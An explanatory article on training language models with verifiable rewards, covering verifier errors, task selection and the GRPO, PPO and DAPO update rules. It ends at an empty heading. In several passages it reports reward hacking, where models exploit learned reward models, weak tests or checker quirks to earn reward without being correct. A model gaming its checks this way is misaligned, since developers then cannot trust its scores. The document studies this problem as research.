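# Training large language models by rewarding correct answers, and finding out what the training built inside them

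## What this training changes, and why the result is hard to read

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, an automatic check marks the attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A single training run can involve millions of attempts. RLVR has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Developers choose the tasks and the check, and they can measure how often the model succeeds, but nobody chooses how it solves the tasks, and finding that out takes separate work.

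### Weights and activations

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a good model puts most of the probability on "George". To produce a whole answer, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Training can make an answer more likely only by changing these token probabilities.

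The weights are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every user and every text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model on which the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning models, has 671 billion of them (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Activations are the intermediate results that the function computes on the way from text to probabilities. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A network alternates between weighted sums of its inputs and simple non-linear operations, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Each output of a weighted sum is a neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. The activations of a network's d neurons together form a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

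Changing one word of the prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and activation, but the model is still hard to inspect because nothing labels what each number represents.

### Three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts with a network with random weights, runs it over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completed a sentence about the president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with text about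 the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers token by token. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but there is far less text and it is more carefully chosen. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage of training OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions.

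Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model has no example answer to copy, so it writes its own answers, something scores each one, and an update rule uses the scores to change the weights. According to Lambert, SFT pushes the model toward particular tokens, while reinforcement learning rates whole responses and can also push the model away from bad ones. The model that enters this stage is the run's starting model. Most developers start from one that has already had some SFT, but DeepSeek-AI also tried starting directly from the base model. Its researchers suspected that answers written by people are poor examples of reasoning, because people tend to leave out the steps where they reflect on and check their work.

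### A learned reward and a checked one

There is no formula for scoring answers to most of what people ask a chatbot, so Ouyang and colleagues learned a score from human judgements. They hired about 40 contractors to rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the reward model only estimates what a few dozen people liked, and it is a neural network with blind spots that nobody has listed. A model trained against it for long enough may find answers that score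 well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

Some tasks allow a simpler reward, because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run submitted code against a set of tests. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. Others had already done this for mathematics. The Tülu project extended it to instructions whose fulfilment a program can check, and made it one stage of a general training recipe. DeepSeek-AI used both rule-based and learned rewards in the same pipeline. The team used only rules for reasoning tasks, because it had seen learned rewards lead to reward hacking in large runs. It used learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule was available, and in the last round of training it limited preference-based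 rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 steps, again because of reward hacking. Another advantage of a checked reward is that a person can read the check, though they cannot read the model it trains in the same way.

Checked rewards became standard for reasoning models within about a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought (reasoning text that precedes the answer). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, with one attempt each, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how it computed the reward, and it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe and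 released the resulting models, so outsiders could study both. Its experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with one reward for correct final answers and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Over 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each (about 5.3 million attempts), its average AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By autumn 2025, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) described RLVR as a leading way to improve models on mathematics and code after pretraining. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that much of the field's effort has moved from pretraining to the stages after it.

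### The reward leaves the method open

A model asked to multiply 17 by 24 might do long multiplication, multiply 17 by 25 and subtract 17, or reproduce an answer from its pretraining data. All three methods give 408 and earn the full reward. On a large and varied set of problems, some methods fail more often than others, and training eliminates those, but methods that succeed equally often are rewarded equally.

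DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, hypothesizing that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. The model developed some welcome habits during training, writing much longer responses and increasingly going back over its own steps, although neither was rewarded. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which was a nuisance. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Language mixing is easy to spot because it appears in the text. A comparable oddity in the activations would have gone unnoticed, and neither the accuracy reward nor the format reward would have discouraged it.

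Rewarding correct answers doesn't determine a model's weights any more than it determines its method. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. If the numbers with which a model represents words are transformed by an invertible matrix, and the inverse matrix is applied in the weights that read them, the stored numbers are different but the model computes exactly what it did before. Such differences are harmless, but they mean that a direct comparison of two models' weights can show a large difference even when the models behave identically. Models that agree on every training problem but compute different functions elsewhere matter more, and they also earn the same reward.

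### One neuron, many jobs

Inspecting neurons one by one mostly fails to reveal the method a language model uses, because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of content. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A feature here is a direction that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content.

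Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colours. Suppose that two neurons have to represent the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour. Red is the point (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), so the three form arrows at equal angles. Any colour is the sum of these arrows, each scaled by the amount of that primary. The first neuron rises with red and falls with green or blue, so it is hard to interpret alone. Different colours can also produce the same activations. A dark red, with red at one third strength and no green or blue, lands on (0.33, 0). So does a salmon pink made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue, because 1 − 0.33 − 0.33 is 0.33 and the green and blue cancel in the second neuron. But if at most two of the three primaries are ever present together, only one mixture reaches each point, because every point lies on one arrow or between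 two neighbouring ones.

Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that networks learn it on their own during training. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it fitted in all five as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features. The same researchers warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

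If it does carry over, the packing makes unusual behaviour harder to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition because they are seldom active at the same time. They are also the features ordinary tests are least likely to activate.

Superposition is probably not the whole explanation either. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain this, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other situations. Its average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.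 If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Next-token training therefore favours a neuron that responds to more than one situation. This is one reason researchers now look for directions that combine many neurons, often with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

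### What an inspector asks

Finding out what an RLVR run changed requires comparing the trained model with the starting model, which may already have had more of the skill than its scores suggested. DeepSeek-AI says that its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. A method that appears after reinforcement learning may be one that the starting model already had but rarely used.

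The next step is to find out what the changed parts do. To show that a part affects the model's behaviour, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. Finding a difference in the activations, or even a direction that reliably tracks some property of the text, is not enough, because information can be readable from a network's activations without the network using it in later computation (Naseem, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*).

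How the model will act in untested situations is the most important question for anyone deciding whether to deploy it, and the one test scores help least to answer. Naseem argues that methods that examine only behaviour give limited guarantees about new situations. There is already some evidence that behaviour changes outside the rewarded tasks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps* lists side effects that can accompany gains in reasoning, including a reduced tendency to decline questions, worse-calibrated confidence and looser adherence to instructions. A developer who tracked only accuracy on mathematics problems would miss these effects.

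## Setting the tasks and the check that awards the reward

Developers first collect tasks and write a verifier for each kind of task. A verifier is a program or procedure that takes a rollout (one complete attempt sampled from the model) and returns its reward, usually 1 or 0. Each task consists of a prompt and whatever the verifier needs to judge a response, such as the known answer or a set of tests. The reward is the update rule's only information about whether an attempt was good, so if the verifier accepts wrong answers, training makes those answers more likely too.

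A developer guide from NVIDIA, which trains the Nemotron language models, recommends running the reward function on 50 to 100 model outputs before training and comparing the scores with one's own judgement. This takes an afternoon at most, and what it reveals depends on the kind of check.

### What each kind of check covers

**Comparison with a known answer.** The verifier checks only whether the response's final answer matches a stored one. A response therefore earns the full reward even if it reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns it a quarter of the time. The comparison is most reliable when an answer can be written in only one way. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, cite them as a case where highly accurate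 checking is possible.

**Unit tests.** For programming tasks, the verifier runs the submitted code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. It can miss any bug that those inputs don't trigger. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a set of 93,244 training tasks released by NVIDIA, in which programming problems have up to 50 tests each and a program must pass all of them to score 1. Plesner and colleagues instead set the reward to the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passed two of three earned 0.67. Partial credit helps on problems that the model rarely solves completely, but it also rewards unfinished programs. Even a large set of tests can fail to catch wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, which found that at least one wrong solution passed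 the tests in 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks.

**Proof checkers.** A model can also write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker verifies every step. Of the common checks, only this one covers the reasoning as well as the result. It can't establish that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone mistranslates a problem into a claim about integers that are both even and odd, the claim is empty because no such integers exist, and a valid proof of it doesn't solve the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and others that nobody could prove.

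**The end state of a simulated environment.** Some tasks require the model to act over many steps, for example by editing files or handling a customer's request. The developer sets up a simulated environment, lets the model work in it and inspects the result. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a model of that name, describes a stage in which the model worked in a fresh, isolated copy of a software project for each rollout. Once it had produced a change to the code, the project's tests were run to give a reward of 1 or 0. Such a check accepts any route to the required state, but it misses side effects that the developer didn't think to inspect, such as a deleted file.

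Full runs of this kind are slow, so NVIDIA used recordings of expert runs for much of its training on multi-step tasks. The model chose the next action at points where it was uncertain, and earned the reward if its action was close enough to the expert's. This is much faster, but the reward measures how closely the model's actions match the expert's rather than whether the model completes the task.

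**A grading model with a rubric.** No program can check medical advice or an essay exactly, so developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response, and have a second language model mark the response against it. The grader can judge things that no simple rule captures, such as whether an explanation is complete, but it can also be badly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite graders that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In one study they cover, a weak grader had a false-positive rate of 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, measured against a panel of stronger models. A better grader reduces such errors, but it does not fix a rubric that lists the wrong criteria.

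### Getting the answer out of the response

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it gives an answer, and the verifier has to find that answer. The usual solution is to require the answer in a set format. *DeepSeek-R1* describes telling the model to put its final result in a specified format, such as inside a box written in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. A program extracts the contents of the box, removes irrelevant differences in notation and compares the result with the stored answer, typically first as text, then as a number, then as an algebraic expression.

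If the right answer is outside the box, the program has nothing to compare and the response scores zero. The developer could avoid rejecting these correct answers by having the program search the whole response for the right value, but then a response that listed every plausible value would pass.

Many developers also attach a reward or penalty to the format. DeepSeek summed its accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. Plesner and colleagues gave 0 to a program that failed to run and −0.25 to a response without the markers that set off a block of code, so a working program outside the markers scored lower than a broken one inside them. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, describes training on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model earned separate rewards for using the wrapper, using each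 number exactly once and hitting the target.

Some of the early rise in reward may therefore come from the model learning to put its answer in the box rather than solving more problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. Scoring the starting model with a more lenient check as well gives some idea of how much of a gain comes from formatting.

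A check can also reject a correct answer inside the box. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a problem in which seven islands each have a one-in-five chance of holding treasure, and the model must find the probability that exactly four do. The stored answer was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match check rejected it.

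Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how common this is by rewriting 4,990 known answers without changing their meaning and running them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. For the default version of one popular checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the expression could be enough. Difficult mathematics was rarely the cause. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers. It allowed numerical answers to differ by one part in 10,000, which is sensible for decimals but meant that it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. Of the off-by-one answers it checked, it accepted all those where the correct answer was at least 10,000 and none where it was smaller. Models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so none of the figures is an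 error rate for a real training run.

### How much of the reward goes to wrong answers

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Then 19% of all attempts are right and accepted (0.95 × 0.20), and 4% are wrong and accepted (0.05 × 0.80). About 17% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong (0.04 / 0.23). This share is much higher than 5% because the model produces four wrong answers for every right one.

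The share changes quickly with the model's accuracy:

| Model is right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers | Right share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.025 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 1.3% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.3% | 50% |

As the model improves, rewards for wrong answers become rare and a growing share of rejected answers are right. The same arithmetic applies to each task separately. A model that averages 80% correct may still solve its hardest tasks only 5% of the time, and on those tasks half of its rewards go to wrong answers.

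Training can still work when the check makes errors like these. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) score a check by the probability that it accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 here. Their analysis predicts that the model improves whenever this score is positive, though more slowly when it is small, and gets worse when it is negative. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards and found that it switched from improving to getting worse at zero, as predicted. But the analysis assumes that a check's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and real checks are also affected by how the answer is written.

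Real checkers seldom make both kinds of error at the same rate either. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, and they did worse on answers from stronger models. So false negatives can grow even faster than in the table, which holds the error rate at 5%. Model-based checkers tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. On 500 problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* counted 52 wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances from a rule-based checker, compared with 81 wrong rejections and 168 wrong acceptances from a language model.

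Huang and colleagues combined the two by using a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take about a quarter longer. Some other grading models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to fool during training, so accuracy measured beforehand is a poor guide to which grader to use.

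### Errors that repeat

Random errors partly cancel out over a long training run. Plesner and colleagues flipped the test results for all attempts at a problem together, deciding anew whether to flip them each time the problem came up. With up to 20% of results flipped, an 8-billion-weight model's average score stayed within about one point of its score without noise, though the uncertainty allowed for a loss of nearly three points. Flipping the results of individual attempts separately did more damage at 10%.

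Weak tests behave differently because they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 Python problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with a larger set (about 105 per problem). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other on new problems. Zhang also audited the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and judged about 48% of them, after weighting, to be actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set.

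The model had already produced the same kinds of wrong program before training, and they didn't become more common during it. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones, but the experiment covered only models with up to 1.5 billion weights and 400 updates. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce whatever triggers the errors. If it can, training can stall or collapse. False negatives can also shape behaviour. In one experiment they describe, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

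### Choosing and mixing the tasks

Tasks that a model always or never solves teach it nothing, because the update works by comparing attempts at the same task. Developers therefore measure the starting model's success rate on each task before training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images, NVIDIA sampled eight attempts per image task and kept the tasks with a success rate below 80%. *TRON* (2026) replaces the fixed list of tasks with 520 programs that each generate visual puzzles and their answers, and training moves to harder levels as the model improves.

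Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model solves a task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight attempts, so a developer who discards every task without a success will lose many useful ones. Removing only the easy tasks raises the share with wrong stored answers, because those tasks look hard. If 20 of 1,000 tasks have wrong answers and the developer drops the 500 easiest, the faulty share doubles from 2% to 4%. Wrong answers are common enough for this to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a figure of 11% for wrong reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

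*Nemotron 3 Super* describes a large run whose main reinforcement-learning stage used 37 datasets and 21 environments, each a kind of task with its own verifier. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science, safety, chat, instruction following, long documents, puzzles and the use of software tools. NVIDIA removed the prompts that the starting model consistently answered correctly and ordered the rest by difficulty. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 rollouts. NVIDIA's developer guide gives a total of about 1.2 million rollouts, which would be roughly 290 steps if they all came from this stage.

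Some of that reward did not come from checking correctness, so RLVR is not quite accurate as a name for the whole stage. A learned model of human preferences supplied rewards throughout, and on 1 to 2% of the prompts the reward also depended on the length of the response. One safety environment discouraged needless refusals, and another trained the model to resist prompts designed to get around its restrictions.

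NVIDIA mixed the domains because training on one environment at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks, while training on all of them together gave stable gains. Its later *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) kept the mixed approach and doubled the batch to 8,192. Mixing makes the result harder to study, because a change in the trained model could come from any of the 21 environments or from several together. To trace changes to a single dataset, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trains a separate small set of added weights on each of five datasets and compares each result with the same starting model. Training on the software-engineering dataset alone raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a test of repairing real software, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

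## Turning rewards into weight changes

After the verifier scores a batch of rollouts, an update rule converts the scores into small changes to the model's weights. Many published runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1-Zero and R1.

In each cycle, the current model generates a group of rollouts for every task in the batch, often 8 or 16 per task, and the verifier scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and rescales the difference to get the rollout's advantage, which is positive for above-average rollouts and negative for below-average ones. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of every token in the batch, and changes the weights to make rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative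 advantages less likely. The updated model generates the next batch of rollouts. Because all the rollouts come from the model itself, training can directly reinforce only what the model has generated at least once.

### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward, the model's average reward over all the answers it might give. For one task, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is

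J = Σ π(y) r(y),

where the sum runs over every possible answer. The update needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which lists how fast J rises with each weight. Changing the weights doesn't change the mark for a given answer, only how often the model gives it, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible answers. But calculus gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so π(y) ∇log π(y) can replace ∇π(y):

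∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

E stands for the average over answers that the model samples. A developer can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling some answers, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging. This gradient is called the policy gradient, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model. The verifier can be any program, because the formula uses only its output.

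The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. The gradient for a whole answer is therefore the sum of the gradients for its tokens, each multiplied by the same reward.

Suppose a model solves a problem by one of two methods, picking the right one with probability 0.2 and the wrong one with probability 0.8. Each method has an adjustable number called a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. If the right method earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the expected reward equals p, the probability of the right method. The slope of the expected reward is p(1 − p) = 0.16 for the right method's logit and −0.16 for the wrong one's, so one step of size 1 raises the first logit by 0.16 and lowers the second by the same amount. The ratio of right to wrong goes from 0.25 to 0.25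 × e^0.32, or about 0.344, and the probability of the right method rises from 0.2 to about 0.26.

Six more steps of the same kind bring it to about 0.82. Progress is much slower for a rare method. If a method starts at 1%, the slope is only 0.0099 and the first step raises its probability to 1.02%. A real model uses the same billions of weights for all of its text, rather than a separate logit for each method, so an update from one problem also changes its behaviour on others.

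### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose the verifier in the example awarded 101 for the right method and 100 for the wrong one. The right method would still earn 1 more, so the expected gradient for its logit would still be 0.16. But a single sample would push that logit by +80.8 if the model used the right method (101 × 0.8) and by −20 if it used the wrong one (100 × −0.2). It would take a huge number of samples for these pushes to average out to 0.16.

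Subtracting a baseline b from every reward removes most of this noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled answer, because the extra term is

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇Σ π(y) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, whatever the weights are. With the average reward of 100.2 as the baseline, the two pushes become 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.16.

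GRPO uses the average reward of the group as its baseline and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to the same size as the six negative ones. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each of the others would have had −0.38.

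The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the reward it is subtracted from. This only shrinks the expected gradient, by an eighth in a group of 8, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to tasks that the model solves very rarely or nearly always.

### The GRPO objective

Sampling is slow, so developers often take several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this by comparing each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. *DeepSeekMath* gives the quantity to maximise as

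E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β KLᵢₜ } ].

G is the number of rollouts in the group, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when it was sampled. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Just after sampling, every ratio is 1, and the gradient of ρA is A ∇log π, which is the policy gradient with an advantage in place of the reward.

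Suppose a token had probability 0.5 at sampling and ε is 0.2. If its rollout has a positive advantage, the updates push its probability up until it reaches 0.6. Above 0.6 the clipped term is constant, so the token gets no further push from this batch. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.4. If other updates have moved the probability the wrong way, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the token still gets its correction.

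GRPO took this clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to allow several rounds of updates on the same data. Clipping has no effect when each batch is used for a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 portions for one update each, so by the last update the model that produced the rollouts was 15 updates old. Many recipes set ε to 0.2, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports a value of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. That value allows an elevenfold increase and sets no lower limit on the ratio, since 1 − 10 is negative. DeepSeek found that tighter limits cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while looser ones risked instability.

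The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. If q is a token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability, the penalty is q − ln q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For a token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, which the coefficient β scales down. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, and R1-Zero's developers set it to 0.001.

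R1-Zero's developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 updates. This limited how fast the model could drift, but not how far it could drift in total. Other developers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *GrowMTP* (2026) used one with a coefficient of 0.01 and a fixed reference model, while *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) used none.

### What PPO and DAPO do differently

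Instead of using groups, PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text written so far, and uses these predictions as the baseline. In principle this gives each token its own advantage. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it adds a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that its task is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the language model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on the MATH problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well.

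In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept GRPO's groups but changed most of the details. Their first GRPO run, from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's run on the same model scored 47%. With all their changes, the score rose to 50%, in half as many updates as DeepSeek used.

Some of the gain came from changing how training handled responses that hit the length limit. By default, these responses were penalized, so sound reasoning could receive a lower reward only for being too long. Excluding these responses from the update raised the score from 30% to 36%. The team later added a penalty that grew gradually as a response approached the limit.

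Another problem was that the upper clipping limit mostly holds back unlikely tokens, which are the ones that could lead to a different approach. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 on one batch, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper ε to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

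DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group. In the original formula, every rollout has the same total weight regardless of length, so each token in a 10,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one. The team found that this let long, repetitive responses become more common. The team also dropped the KL term, reasoning that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding groups in which every rollout got the same reward. The changes were added one at a time, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

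### Groups that give no signal

If all the rollouts in a group fail, or all succeed, each one's reward equals the group average. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, the chance that all the rollouts in a group of 8 fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal | Information per result |
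|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 53% | 0.08 bits |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 4% | 0.29 bits |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | under 0.001% | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically none | 1 bit |

A larger group is more likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers, but it takes more compute. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. DAPO instead keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with groups that have mixed results. At a success rate of 1%, a developer needs to sample about 13 groups of 8 on average, or 104 rollouts, to find one such group. Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling had little effect on total training time, since the run needed fewer updates.

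As the model improves during training, more groups consist entirely of correct answers and so provide no signal. Fewer tasks then contribute to each update, unless the developer replaces the easy tasks with harder ones.

### Every token gets the same advantage

In standard GRPO, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. If a model makes an arithmetic error, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes both the error and the correction more likely. If it reasons correctly for nine steps and goes wrong on the tenth, the update makes all ten less likely. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each part of a long attempt contributed to the result, and GRPO relies on averaging over many rollouts to do this.

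Averaging over many attempts works in principle. Suppose the model makes a certain slip in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 30% of the attempts with the slip and 50% of those without it, so its overall success rate is 40%. Before rescaling, the average advantage of attempts with the slip is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so training makes the slip less common on average. But 30% of the attempts with the slip succeed, and training on those makes the slip more likely. Training therefore requires many attempts at similar problems before the difference stands out from the noise.

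If a habit makes no difference to success, its average advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't consistently push the model toward or away from it. The habit can still become more or less common by chance, or through updates aimed at other behaviour that uses the same weights. A trained model may therefore have habits that never helped it earn a reward.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried a more precise method, process supervision. A learned reward model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A mistake near the end then no longer lowers the score of every earlier step in the same way. The drawback is that this adds another neural network, which the model can learn to exploit.

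### At most one bit per attempt

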